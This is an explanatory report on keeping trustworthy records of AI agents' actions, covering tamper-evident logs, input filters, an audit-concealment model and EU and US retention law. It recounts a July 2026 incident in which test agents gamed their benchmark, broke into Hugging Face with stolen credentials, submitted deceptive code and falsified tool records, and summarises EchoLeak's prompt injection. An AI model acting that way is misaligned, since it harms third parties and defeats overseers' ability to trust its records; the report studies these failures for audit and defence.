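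Structured records also made searches more precise. A text search of the plain log for the policy check on a destructive action returned 79 entries, of which one was correct, while a search by field returned only the correct one.

The recorder stores the text of each event separately and can encrypt each text with its own key, so a company could let an investigator read three events out of a thousand. This partly addresses the worry about large archives of private text. But the recorder derives each event's key from a group key, and each group key from one master secret. Anyone who obtained a group key through a court order could read every event in that group. Destroying an event's key also doesn't make its text permanently unreadable, because anyone with the group key or the master secret can recompute the destroyed key.

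AEGIS, the other system, intercepts each tool call before it runs, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to approve. It signs each record with a key specific to the agent and adds it to a hash chain. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds for the whole interception, including the scan for attacks. The design should expose a changed record, but Yuan and colleagues tested whether AEGIS blocks attacks, not whether it detects tampering with its log.

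According to *Auditable Agents* (2026), AEGIS records identify the agent that made a call but not the full chain of people and agents that delegated the task. Shah and Kathrotia add that neither AEGIS nor the Agent Flight Recorder, as described, records compaction. A developer who used either one for the invoice agent would also have to store the compaction summaries and a record of every change the sanitizer made.

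Other measurements suggest that speed is no obstacle. In *Authenticated Workflows* (2026), signing takes about 102 microseconds, checking a signature about 89, and updating a hash chain less than 15. *Governed MCP* (2026) reports 0.73 microseconds for a chained record inside an operating system. That chain starts over whenever the machine restarts, so by itself it wouldn't reveal that someone had deleted the records of an entire earlier session.

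### Unchanged, true and complete

All these methods show that a record has not changed since it was written, but if the operator is dishonest, they show only that it has not changed since an outside party received a hash covering it. Suppose the harness writes a record at 09:14, an outside party receives the latest hash at 09:20, and an auditor checks the record in July. The auditor can rule out changes after 09:20, but has to trust the operator for the six minutes before that.

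None of the methods can show that the record was accurate at 09:14. Suppose the sanitizer runs inside the email tool, and the harness treats the filtered email as the original. The harness hashes it, signs it and sends the hash to a timestamp authority. Every later check succeeds, even though the record labelled "original copy" has a placeholder where the account number should be. Stronger cryptography wouldn't help, because the email was altered before it was hashed.

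The methods can't show that the log is complete either. If someone removes record 12 and leaves 11 and 13, the numbering reveals a gap, but an action that never reached the recorder leaves none. AEGIS doesn't cover calls that bypass its software, and the Agent Flight Recorder can't detect events an operator left out before sealing their group. Shah and Kathrotia point out that an attacker might steer an agent towards an unlogged channel, or flood the harness with events until its buffer overflows. Their design also depends on the harness being sound and the operator being unable to rewrite the store.

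An auditor can test completeness only by comparing the log with something outside it. For the invoice agent, the bank statement should show one transfer for each payment record, and the mail server's log should show one access for each email the harness recorded as read. *Mandato* (2026) proposes a test of this kind for a system that records agents' actions. Its developers would crash parts of the system on purpose, count the calls that reached the outside service, and check that each has a log record. They have published the plan but no results.

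Special hardware can reduce the need to trust the operator. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) compares an agent's log to a logbook that an aircraft's crew write themselves. A flight data recorder is more credible because its manufacturer seals it and an independent investigator opens it. For an agent, a protected part of the processor measures the running software and signs the result, which an outside party checks against a published version of the harness. This would show that the operator hadn't replaced the logging code. It would not help if the published code logs the wrong copy, and an attacker who steals the hardware's key can forge the result.

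The auditor's independence also matters. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) considers an agent that matches invoices with purchase orders and delivery receipts. It gives a grade of zero to the agent's own monthly report, and also to an internal audit team that uses a second agent from the same model family and relies on the provider's logs. In a more independent arrangement, an outside firm repeats the matching with another vendor's model and fixed rules, using tool-call records signed by protected hardware that outside witnesses can confirm. The grades come from reasoning about the three arrangements, not from an experiment.

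### Who writes the log, and when

Because later checks can't repair a false or missing entry, the order of events at the moment of recording matters more than the choice of cryptography. For the supplier's email, the order should be:

1. The harness fetches the email with any cleaning inside the mail tool switched off, so that it receives the original copy.
2. It computes the hash and sends a numbered record and an encrypted copy of the email to a separate store. The harness has permission to add entries there but not to change or delete them.
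3. The store confirms that it has saved both.
4. The harness passes the email to the filter, which has no access to the store.
5. The harness records the hash of the filtered copy, the rule and version that produced it, and later the hash of the complete model input.
6. Every few minutes, a separate program sends the latest hash to an outside party.

The agent has no access to the store, and its account can't reach the signing key. Only the harness writes entries, as in Shah and Kathrotia's design.

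The operator also has to decide what happens if the store doesn't respond. When its blockchain is unavailable, the Agent Flight Recorder lets the agent continue and catches up later. This is reasonable for the outside hash, since the local record still exists. If the harness can't save even the local record, an agent that makes payments should probably stop, while an agent that only searches the web could continue and log the gap afterwards. But if the payment agent stops, an attacker who can overload the store can halt the company's payments.

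### Agents that expect an audit

Outsiders or the operator might falsify the record, and an agent may also learn to do so. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) models an agent that can break a rule and then spend effort hiding the violation. In the model, more frequent audits deter some violations, but agents that still break the rule hide it more thoroughly.

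A simplified version with invented numbers, not Gans and Holden's own equations, shows why. An agent gains *g* from a violation. The provider audits a share *p* of runs, and an audit that finds the violation costs the agent 100 points. The agent can remove a share *h* of the evidence, which reduces the chance that an audit finds anything to 1 − *h* and costs the agent 50*h*² points. Its net gain is

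*g* − 100*p*(1 − *h*) − 50*h*²

The agent does best by setting *h* equal to *p*, so it hides more as audits become more frequent.

| Share of runs audited | Evidence the agent hides | Violations deterred | Chance of catching a violation that still happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | Those worth less than 18 points | 16% |
| 50% | 50% | Those worth less than 37.5 points | 25% |
| 80% | 80% | Those worth less than 48 points | 16% |
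| 100% | 100% | Those worth less than 50 points | 0% |

Raising the audit rate from 50% to 80% deters more violations but catches a smaller share of those that still occur. An operator who tracked only the number of violations found might conclude that the agents were behaving much better than they were.

A larger penalty doesn't solve this while the agent can erase everything. The agent loses 50 points for complete concealment whatever the penalty, so it will still commit any violation worth more than that. Gans and Holden conclude that in this case the provider has to make violations less rewarding or concealment harder. Nordqvist (2026) explains in *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase* that one way to make violations less rewarding is to give an agent credit for stopping when it can't complete a task safely.

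The result changes if some evidence always survives. Suppose a store outside the agent's reach gives each audit at least a 10% chance of finding the violation. The provider could then audit only 1% of runs and deter a violation worth 60 points with any penalty above 60,000, since 0.01 × 0.1 × 60,000 = 60. A person couldn't pay such a fine, but the provider writes the agent's training objective and can set the penalty as high as it likes. Gans and Holden also require that the agent can't predict which runs the provider will audit.

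This model is theoretical, and real agents may not weigh trade-offs so neatly. But the behaviour it describes has occurred. In a July 2026 incident, agents developed ways to make a command record show actions they hadn't taken.

*Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) reaches a similar result with a different model, in which agents have more reason to tamper with the evidence when the check on where an answer came from is more credible. Agents in the model respond to what they expect the check to do, not to what it actually does. One remedy is to raise the perceived risk of detection with honeytokens, false data that alerts the defender when someone uses it. For example, a company might leave a fake password for its log store, one that no legitimate program would use, where a snooping agent would find it.

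### A custody record for the supplier's email

The record below covers the original copy of the email, E17, from its arrival to the investigation. It follows the list of minimum contents in ISO/IEC 27037, but the names and times are invented. The supplier complained in July that it hadn't been paid.

| When | Who | What they did, and why | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 June, 09:02:31 | Company mail server | Received the message and put it in the accounts mailbox | Mail server log and message identifier |
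| 8 June, 09:14:07 | Harness, for the accounts department | Fetched the email to pay invoice 2207; saved the original as E17 before any filter ran | SHA-256 hash of E17; signed record in the hash chain |
| 8 June, 09:14:07 | Sanitizer, version 3.2 | Worked on a copy; replaced one sentence under the changed-account rule to protect the agent | Hash of the filtered copy, E17-F; position and length of the removed sentence |
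| 8 June, 09:14:08 | Harness | Put E17-F in the model input; the model did not receive E17 | Hash of the complete model input |
| 8 June, 09:20:00 | Outside timestamp authority | Signed the latest hash of the log; did not receive the email | Timestamp and the authority's public key |
| 16 July, 10:30 | R. Patel, records manager | Released a read-only copy of E17 for case 52, with the finance director's approval | Hash of the copy matches the hash from 8 June |
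| 16 July, 10:50 | L. Moreau, investigator | Opened the copy in the head office; phoned the supplier on a known number and read out the account | Access log and signed note of the call |
| 16 July, 15:10 | L. Moreau, investigator | Returned the copy and reported no changes | Hash still matches |

This record's main weakness is that someone with access to the mailbox could have altered the email in the twelve minutes before the harness fetched it. The harness would then have saved the altered version.

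The original copy can help close this gap. Many mail systems sign outgoing messages with DKIM, a standard that covers the body and selected headers. An investigator can check the signature only on the unaltered message, because replacing even one sentence normally makes the check fail. A valid signature from the supplier's domain would show that the message passed through a system authorised to sign for that domain and that nobody changed the signed parts afterwards. It wouldn't rule out a criminal who had taken over the supplier's real account. Companies replace their DKIM keys from time to time, so the harness should save the public key with the email.

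## What investigators have been able to reconstruct

Few real investigations start from a record as good as the one for E17, and people disagree about how much that matters. Some want to store everything, arguing that one missing email can hide the cause of an incident, while others want to store little because they think investigators can usually manage with what survives. Detailed public investigations of agents are still rare, but a report on one from August 2026 describes the evidence closely enough to test both claims.

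### What an investigator needs

Ezell and colleagues divide the causes of an incident into three groups. System factors are developers' choices, such as the training data, the standing instructions and the design of the harness. Contextual factors are specific to the task, such as a vague request, a broken tool or a hostile web page. Cognitive errors are faults in how the agent handled its inputs, whether it overlooked something, misunderstood it, chose badly or carried out a good choice wrongly. This last group describes observable behaviour and doesn't assume that agents think as people do.

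A filter can make one kind of cause look like another. To an investigator who had only the supplier's original email, the agent would appear to have overlooked the account number, which is a cognitive error. The real cause was a system factor, because the filter had deleted the number before the agent read the email.

To distinguish such causes, Ezell and colleagues ask for activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about the agent's tools. The logs in an incident report can be redacted, but they want the company to keep the full text in its own records. The table lists what they would have companies retain and how an input filter could affect each item if the operator stored only filtered text.

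| What to retain | What a filter could do to it |
|---|---|
| Complete inputs and outputs of the model and every other component | Leave only the filtered text |
| Times, anonymised user and session identifiers, location, and the component involved | Usually nothing, though a fixed redaction label can merge two users |
| Logs for a default period, extended for investigations and for riskier work such as purchases | Remove text before storage, so that a longer period doesn't help |
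| System documentation, and a change log for each version of the model and harness | Nothing, but the change log has to cover the filter too |
| A way for investigators to run the same model version in the same environment | Nothing, but they also need the complete model input |
| What each tool returned, including errors | Remove any of it |
| What the agent tried to do with each tool, and how it got access | Hide account numbers and credentials |
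| The state of the tool before, during and after use, such as the contents of a shopping cart | Drop the earlier states |

Filtering does the most damage to the evidence for contextual causes, because that evidence is mainly what the agent read. Some customers also have agreements under which the developer stores nothing, and Ezell and colleagues accept that this may make a full investigation impossible.

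### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI let two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examine the agents' behaviour. Their report is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

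The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which each had to break into a program through one specified flaw. The test's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into that way. Many agents with impossible tasks looked for a way to cheat and found they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents used the store this way, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored.

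The messages were retrieved content, since each agent fetched them from outside itself and often acted on them. The investigators therefore had to know what was on the board and which agents had read it, much as an auditor of the invoice needs both the original email and the model input. They had two main sources:

- **The board:** a bulk copy of about 1.2 million entries. Most were fragments of files, and together they made up about 6,000 files and 63,000 other messages.
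- **The transcripts:** about 1,300 records of single agents, with their actions and raw reasoning. Many were millions of tokens long.

Wijk and colleagues matched messages to the agents that wrote and read them. This allowed them to trace the attack from the first message on 8 July, through the discovery of exposed credentials on 10 July, to the break-in on 11 July, and to show that a single agent had assigned much of the early work.

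Hugging Face had a separate record of the same events. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes running AI analysis agents over a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. Hugging Face reports that it cut off the attackers on 13 July, and OpenAI's transcripts show the agents losing access on that date. Few agent investigations have an outside record to compare with the operator's own.

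### A keyword search that missed most of the attack

OpenAI chose the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, such as Hugging Face's web address or the vulnerabilities the agents had used. To find out what this search had missed, Wijk and colleagues drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. They found the agent responsible for only three of the fifteen messages that concerned the attack.

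OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six of the fifteen. It then repeated the test on about 300 messages that clearly concerned the attack and traced 25% of them. Allowing for authors the search had missed, the first set contained roughly 30% of the agents' activity.

OpenAI used a much simpler rule for the next set, taking every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the board's location. This produced 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set. The search found nearly every agent that had been in contact with the others, whereas the earlier one could find only agents whose transcripts matched what OpenAI already knew about the attack.

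The larger set let the investigators correct some mistakes. They had taken the word "PHASEONE" in the messages to mean a stage of some project, but it was the name of an agent, usually the one that had been assigning the work. They also found that about 7% of the transcripts contained some falsified tool calls, all of them small tests as far as they could tell.

Keyword searches also miss relevant messages in more ordinary work. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) brings together methods from the UK and US government AI institutes, METR and several research groups. In its worked example, a model scored surprisingly badly on a cybersecurity test. The researchers suspected it was refusing some tasks, and searched its messages for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few refusals, but reading the transcripts turned up others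 that were worded quite differently.

Dubois and colleagues advise reading some transcripts before designing an automated search. They suggest a random sample, plus very long and very short runs, runs with tool errors, and runs that succeeded suspiciously fast. A reader short of time can look at about five turns on either side of an interesting moment.

Their advice on preparing logs needs to be applied more carefully when investigating an incident. It includes removing incomplete runs and sensitive information, and their sample code keeps only the runs marked "complete". Keeping only complete runs makes sense when comparing test scores. In the Hugging Face case, however, some agents appear to have crashed their own workspaces while experimenting, and other transcripts stop early for unknown reasons. An investigator who discarded incomplete runs would have lost some of the most informative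 ones.

### Estimating when each action happened

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run, but no times for individual actions. OpenAI told the investigators that it couldn't reconstruct the missing times with the time and computing power available.

Wijk and colleagues recovered them from the text. Agents sometimes learned the real time by accident, for instance when a web server included it in a reply. If an agent saw time *t*₁ at message *a* of its transcript and time *t*₂ at message *b*, the estimate for a message *k* between them is

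*t*(*k*) = *t*₁ + (*t*₂ − *t*₁) × (*k* − *a*)/(*b* − *a*)

If an agent saw a timestamp of 14:00 at message 200 and 14:10 at message 240, message 216 can be estimated at 14:04, because it is 16/40 of the way between them. This assumes every message took the same time, so the estimate will be off if one command ran much longer than the others.

To measure the error, the investigators hid known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. Across about 139,000 cases the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The worst was wrong by about nine hours. This test makes the method look more accurate than it is, because known times tend to come in clusters and hiding one usually leaves another close by.

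OpenAI then looked up the exact times of 20 actions. The estimates were right to within seconds for the ten actions where the agent had seen the time, and to within a few minutes for the ten that lay between known times. That is accurate enough to put most of a week's events in order, but not always to tell which of two agents did something first. Wijk and colleagues mention inaccurate times as one possible reason why a few agents seem to have made a discovery before the agent that announced it.

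### How much was still missing

With the larger set, the investigators repeated the test on another 100 random messages from the board.

| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the action that wrote the message | 93 |
| Found the likely agent, but its transcript ends before the message | 3 |
| Found the agent, but a reset had erased that part of its transcript | 2 |
| Found the likely agent, but not the action, for unknown reasons | 1 |
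| Found an agent whose script probably sent the message | 1 |
| Found no agent | 1 |

The rows add up to 101. The four middle rows total seven messages, but the total in the report's text is six, so one message probably appears twice.

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts contain a bit over 90% of it. With 93 successes in a sample of 100, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 86% to 97%. The test did not cover messages that agents exchanged elsewhere. OpenAI estimates that this board held at least 95% of what agents passed through the package store, and the investigators found a little more on outside services.

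Part of the gap was caused by resets of the container, the closed-off workspace in which an agent runs its programs. A reset erased the latest part of the transcript and returned the agent's own memory to an earlier state, but messages already on the board stayed there. One agent found messages it had written and noted in its reasoning that it didn't remember sending them. The investigators could tell that this activity was missing only because a second record survived outside the container.

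OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, a week after the period under study. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that hosted it, so they could probably have edited or deleted messages. The investigators saw only failed attempts to do so, but they had no transcripts from the last days before the copy. They think tampering is unlikely but can't rule it out. If an outside party had held a hash of the board from 13 July, anyone could have checked for later changes.

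In October 2026, METR drew the general lesson that as AI systems start to cover up misbehaviour, companies should protect the tools that observe those systems as security-critical infrastructure.

### Investigators who relied on AI analysts

The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices. At an average of three million tokens each, 1,300 transcripts would contain nearly three billion words, which would take one person almost a century to read at 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, 250 days a year.

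The researchers gave most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and used about $400,000 of free credits. Perrigo (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* that the researchers themselves warn this reliance could weaken the investigation. GPT-5.6 Sol also accounted for about 5% of the agents involved in the incident.

The analysts made mistakes that took the investigators some time to notice. One left a lot of data out of an early chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with a harmless-sounding description. The first analyst didn't clearly say that this was deceptive. A second analyst, asked to review the case, suggested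 that the first might have exaggerated the problem, because other agents had approved the submission.

Wijk and colleagues found no sign that the analysts lied, but they aren't confident they would have noticed a lie. They also think a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. But nobody had that much time, and the investigators often had to accept the analysts' conclusions without fully checking them.

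The size of the archive complicates the case for storing everything. Nobody can read all of it, so people see it mostly through summaries, which have the same faults as the summaries that filters produce for agents. Unlike an agent, though, an investigator who doubts a summary can still open the transcript. The investigators caught some of the errors by doing this for selected passages.

### Arguments over the terms of access

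OpenAI set the dates under study and agreed a list of seven questions with the investigators. The agreement excluded the causes of the behaviour in training, the agents' earlier use of message boards, and a separate break-in to OpenAI's own systems that continued after 13 July.

Fortune (2026) quotes Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, who thinks these limits made a genuinely independent investigation impossible. He compares the inquiry to investigating a plane crash after someone had destroyed the wreckage. In a letter to OpenAI, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cites press reports that the company dictated the terms and provided data for only one week. The letter adds that researchers later found nearly 20,000 posts, and suggests that the operation was broader than OpenAI had acknowledged.

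In late July, shortly before this investigation began, METR published its own list of what such investigations require. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarizes the list, which makes a useful comparison.

| Access that METR recommended | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents |
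| Complete transcripts or working environments | Nearly complete transcripts for one week, and no direct access to OpenAI's systems |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None |

Wijk and colleagues describe OpenAI more favorably than the critics do. The company first offered them two days on its premises, then invited them back twice after they reported gaps in the data. It also answered their questions and shared more than a thousand transcripts that it described as unredacted. Wijk and colleagues consider the exercise an excellent precedent.

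The investigators also disclose that OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work, and limited them to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. They say that, except where they note otherwise, these cuts removed nothing important to their conclusions. While drafting, they considered that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and they acknowledge that this affected some of their decisions.

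The critics are right that the report can't show how widespread the behaviour was. Their objection applies less to its findings about the week, because the investigators measured how much they were missing, told OpenAI, and obtained most of the missing material. Without the first test of 100 messages, they might have published conclusions based on less than a third of the activity.

The loss of access to the model is more serious. OpenAI says it deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and closed it to researchers. The investigators could read what its agents had done, but without the model they couldn't change one message and rerun an agent to see whether it would still have joined the attack.

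### What the case shows about filters

These gaps came from container resets, transcripts that ended early, unrecorded times, and limits on access. None came from filtering the agents' inputs, so we can't tell from this case how much evidence the investigators would have lost to a sanitizer or a summary.

The investigators depended heavily on exact text. The successful search looked for the literal name of the board's location. They traced messages by finding the same wording in agents' transcripts. The estimated times came from stray dates in tool outputs that were irrelevant to the agents' tasks. If OpenAI had kept only filtered text, a redactor that masked web addresses could have made the search fail, a summary that paraphrased messages could have made them untraceable, and a pruner would likely have dropped the dates.

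Hashes alone would have worked poorly here. Agents usually posted a message by running a longer command that contained it, and the command's hash wouldn't match the message's. The harness would have had to hash each message separately, before anybody knew that agents were sending messages. Hashes also couldn't have shown why the agents joined the attack, which investigators learned by reading the agents' reasoning.

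The investigators reached firm conclusions with several per cent of the activity missing. The resets seem to have erased activity largely regardless of what it was about, so the rest was still a fair sample. People who favour keeping less can fairly cite this result, but a sanitizer removes text based on its content, so what it leaves may not be a fair sample. Suppose it deletes one 15-word sentence from each of 1,000 emails of 300 words. It has removed 5% of the text, a smaller share than the investigators were missing. If those sentences are the notices of changed bank accounts, it has removed all the evidence that a fraud investigator wants.

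### Incidents that began with retrieved text

EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot described earlier, is a clearer case of retrieved content causing harm. Ezell and colleagues tried to explain it from public information. They could suggest a cause in each of their three groups but couldn't confirm the details of any:

- **System:** Copilot's harness caught neither the hostile email nor the confidential data on its way out. Its design isn't public, so outsiders can't tell why.
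- **Context:** an email contained a malicious request. Nobody outside knows much about which other wordings would have worked.
- **Cognition:** the model may have mistaken the hidden commands for the user's, or recognised them as hostile and obeyed anyway.

The right repair depends on the last uncertainty. If the model confused the two sources, clearer labels might help, but if it recognised the commands as hostile and obeyed them anyway, they probably wouldn't. The model's reasoning might show which happened. Outsiders would also need the change log for Copilot's defences to judge whether Microsoft's fix was adequate.

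The researchers who demonstrated the flaw presumably had the original hostile email, but outsiders lacked the records from inside the product, which Microsoft may well have.

Dubois and colleagues report that in AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful requests, the tools' error messages included the full path of the files in use, which contained the word "benchmark". This revealed to the model that it was being tested, which could have changed how it behaved. Researchers discovered this only later. A redactor that masked file paths in the logs, or a pruner that dropped error messages, would have hidden the clue from them.

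The best example of a successful reconstruction is still Dabirsiaghi's staged experiment with the coding harness pi, in which the session log exposed the false approval in the summary.

### Finding the step that went wrong

Even with a complete trace, somebody still has to work out which step caused the failure, a task researchers call failure attribution. On Who&When, an early benchmark of failed runs by teams of agents, the best method identified the exact step in 14.2% of cases. That figure is from 2025, and models have improved a great deal since.

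Better models can't recover links the log never recorded, though. This is why ordinary traces did much worse than transfer records in Shah and Kathrotia's test.

The Hugging Face investigators found the exact action behind most of the messages they sampled. They knew what each message said and had to find where an agent wrote it. That is easier than failure attribution, which requires identifying which of many plausible steps caused the failure. Often no single passage in the trace contains that answer.

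Dubois and colleagues suggest giving a model the transcript and asking it to find the "critical juncture", the point where the agent departed from a known correct solution. This method suits tests, which often come with a solution. They also note that automated scanners find explicit signs of a problem more reliably than subtle ones, and work best when people check the results.

An ordinary trace of the invoice case would list a mailbox search at step 4 and a payment at step 9. A model asked to find the mistake would probably choose the payment, because that is where the money went to the wrong account. It couldn't choose the filter's deletion of the new account number at step 4, because the trace would have no entry for it.

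## What the law requires to be kept, and for how long

The law may have required the company in the invoice example to record that the filter deleted a sentence, or to keep the sentence itself, depending on where the company is, what its agent does and who might sue. Some laws require operators to keep records, others require them to delete personal data, and both can apply to the same email.

### The AI Act's logging duties

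The logging duties in the European Union's AI Act apply only to "high-risk" systems. These include AI in regulated products such as medical devices (Annex I), and AI used for certain listed purposes, such as choosing job applicants or scoring people's credit (Annex III). An agent that reads job applications would be high-risk, but the invoice agent probably isn't, because paying suppliers isn't on the list.

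Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* gives three purposes for the log:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or may have undergone a substantial modification
- helping the provider, the company that sells the system under its own name, to monitor it once it is on the market
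- helping the deployer, the company that uses the system, to monitor its operation

Articles 19 and 26 set the retention period. According to activeMind.legal's *Article 19*, providers must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, a European Commission page, gives the same minimum for deployers. Both duties cover only logs under the company's control, and other laws, particularly data protection law, can override them. Banks and other financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires, as datenschutz notizen's *AI logging under the EU AI Act* explains.

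None of these duties applies yet. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. It did not amend the logging articles. A system already on the market before the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

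Sharif proposed a log format that stores hashes instead of text. The August 2026 revision of the proposal still gives the old start date of 2 August 2026 and wrongly places the six-month minimum in Article 12. Developers who adopt the format should check the proposal's legal claims against the official text.

The same regulation lets the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for AI, order some operators to keep any data and documents it considers necessary for checking compliance. This power mainly concerns companies that make both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, and AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. The postponement doesn't apply to this power. An order could cover both original and filtered copies, but only those that still exist.

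### Whether a deleted sentence is an "event"

The Act doesn't define "event", and aai-institute's *Record-keeping* notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record. Suppose a hiring agent reads a referee's letter that says, "Please ignore my previous letter, which described a different candidate." A sanitizer could easily mistake this for an injected instruction and delete it, and the agent could then reject the applicant because of the earlier letter.

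Article 12 itself provides the best argument that the log needn't contain the letter. It requires logs of input data for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, and only when a search finds a match. That rule would be unnecessary if every high-risk system already had to log its inputs.

The purposes of the log support the opposite conclusion. Wrongly rejecting an applicant may affect a fundamental right, and nobody could identify the cause from a log that omitted the deletion. This is a good reason to record that a filter changed the letter, when it did so, and under which rule. It is a weaker reason to store the letter itself, since a reference to a copy in the company's recruitment files might be enough.

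The definition of input data also leaves unclear whether the original or the filtered version counts. It covers data that a system receives or acquires and "on the basis of which the system produces an output". The hiring system acquired the original letter but based its output on the filtered copy. So even the rule for biometric systems leaves some doubt about what to log when a filter alters an image before the search.

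Replacing a filter may also matter under Article 12, because the change could count as a substantial modification if the provider hadn't planned for it in the original assessment and it affects whether the system complies. A careful provider would therefore log each change of filter version.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that when people and AI share high-risk work, even a log of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors does not satisfy Article 12. It contends that many serious failures come from confusion over who was responsible for what, or from oversight that nobody carried out. In the hiring example, a recruiter may have approved the rejection without opening either letter, and copies of the letters would not show this.

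### Draft standards for AI logs

Technical standards could answer some of these questions. When a provider follows a European standard that the Commission has formally accepted, authorities presume that the provider meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Two logging standards are in preparation. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard, supplies the technical detail, and that prEN 18229-1, a European standard, builds on it and links it to the Act.

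The draft international standard *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (CEN-CENELEC, 2025) says that logs "can include" input data, including information from external sources. It requires logging of inputs relevant to detecting an event, as often as is feasible and as the risk demands. Potential attacks are among the listed triggers for logging, so a sanitizer that finds a suspected injection would probably have to create a log entry. When a pruner drops a sentence as irrelevant, no listed trigger applies as clearly.

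The draft also treats redaction as an ordinary task of the logging software, so a log could satisfy the standard and still lack the original text. The provider has to explain and justify limits imposed for privacy in the technical documentation, where an auditor could at least learn why the text is missing.

According to *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German engineering association VDE, logs must capture error details, how errors were handled, and context such as times and component identifiers. The summary does not list retrieved text. In CEN-CENELEC's European draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the only clause titled "Input data" is in the part on remote biometric identification.

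Neither standard was final when Smith wrote in June 2026. In mid-November, the German standards body DIN still listed the international one as a project in *Artificial intelligence*. The catalogue entry for the 2025 draft gives 14 June 2027 as the publication date, which would leave providers of Annex III systems less than six months to adopt the standard.

### Duties to delete

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to retrieved text that relates to an identifiable living person, as most business emails do. Article 5 requires that personal data be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for a stated purpose. It also forbids keeping the data in identifiable form for longer than that purpose requires. The regulation sets no standard period, so each operator has to choose one and be able to defend it.

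Under Article 17, people can ask an operator to erase their data, for instance when the operator no longer needs it. The operator normally has one month to respond. Among other exceptions, it may keep data that it needs to comply with a legal obligation or to establish, exercise or defend legal claims.

The first exception covers only what a law requires an operator to keep, and Article 12 of the AI Act doesn't clearly require keeping the text of an email. An operator that stores original emails for audit will therefore usually have to rely on its own "legitimate interests" and weigh them against the interests of the people in the emails, who can object.

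The exception for legal claims covers more but still depends on necessity. The UK regulator's guidance allows an organisation to keep information to defend itself against possible future claims, but only if the information could be relevant to such a claim, and only while one could still arise. A company could justify keeping the supplier's email on this basis, but would find it harder to justify keeping a copy of every message the agent opened while looking for it.

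Together, the AI Act and the GDPR give providers an incentive to log less. The AI Act's six-month minimum applies to whatever the logs contain, so a provider that logs full emails must in principle keep them for six months, while one that logs only hashes has much less personal data to protect. The maximum fines also favour deletion. They are €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking the GDPR's basic principles, compared with €15 million or 3% for breaking the AI Act's logging duties.

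The GDPR doesn't forbid keeping both versions of an email, though. Investigating fraud and security failures is a legitimate purpose, and an operator has a reasonable case for keeping both versions if it limits how long it keeps them and how many people can read them.

### A rule that demands originals

Some industries have much stricter record-keeping rules. In the United States, Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for themselves or their clients, to keep the "originals of all communications received" that relate to their business. Firms must keep these records for at least three years, the first two in an easily accessible place.

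Until 2023 the firms had to store electronic records in a form that nobody could overwrite or erase. They can now instead choose a system that records every change and deletion, with the time and the person responsible where applicable, and that can recreate the original. A filter that overwrote a client's email in the archive would meet neither standard, but the firm could still filter a copy.

However, this part of the rule requires the firm to keep the client's email but not the version the agent saw. A firm could comply by archiving every incoming message and still have no record of what its agent read before moving the client's money. This part also doesn't cover web pages the agent consulted, because they are not communications received by the firm.

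### A court that stopped routine deletion

A court can override an operator's deletion schedule. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in 2023, and other publishers brought similar cases. The publishers wanted evidence of what ChatGPT had written for its users, and argued that OpenAI was deleting chats that contained some of it.

On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted and logs from business customers who used OpenAI's API on ordinary terms. OpenAI objected that the order broke its privacy commitments, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld it in June. The duty to save new logs ended on 26 September, after about four and a half months, but the logs already saved remained available for the case.

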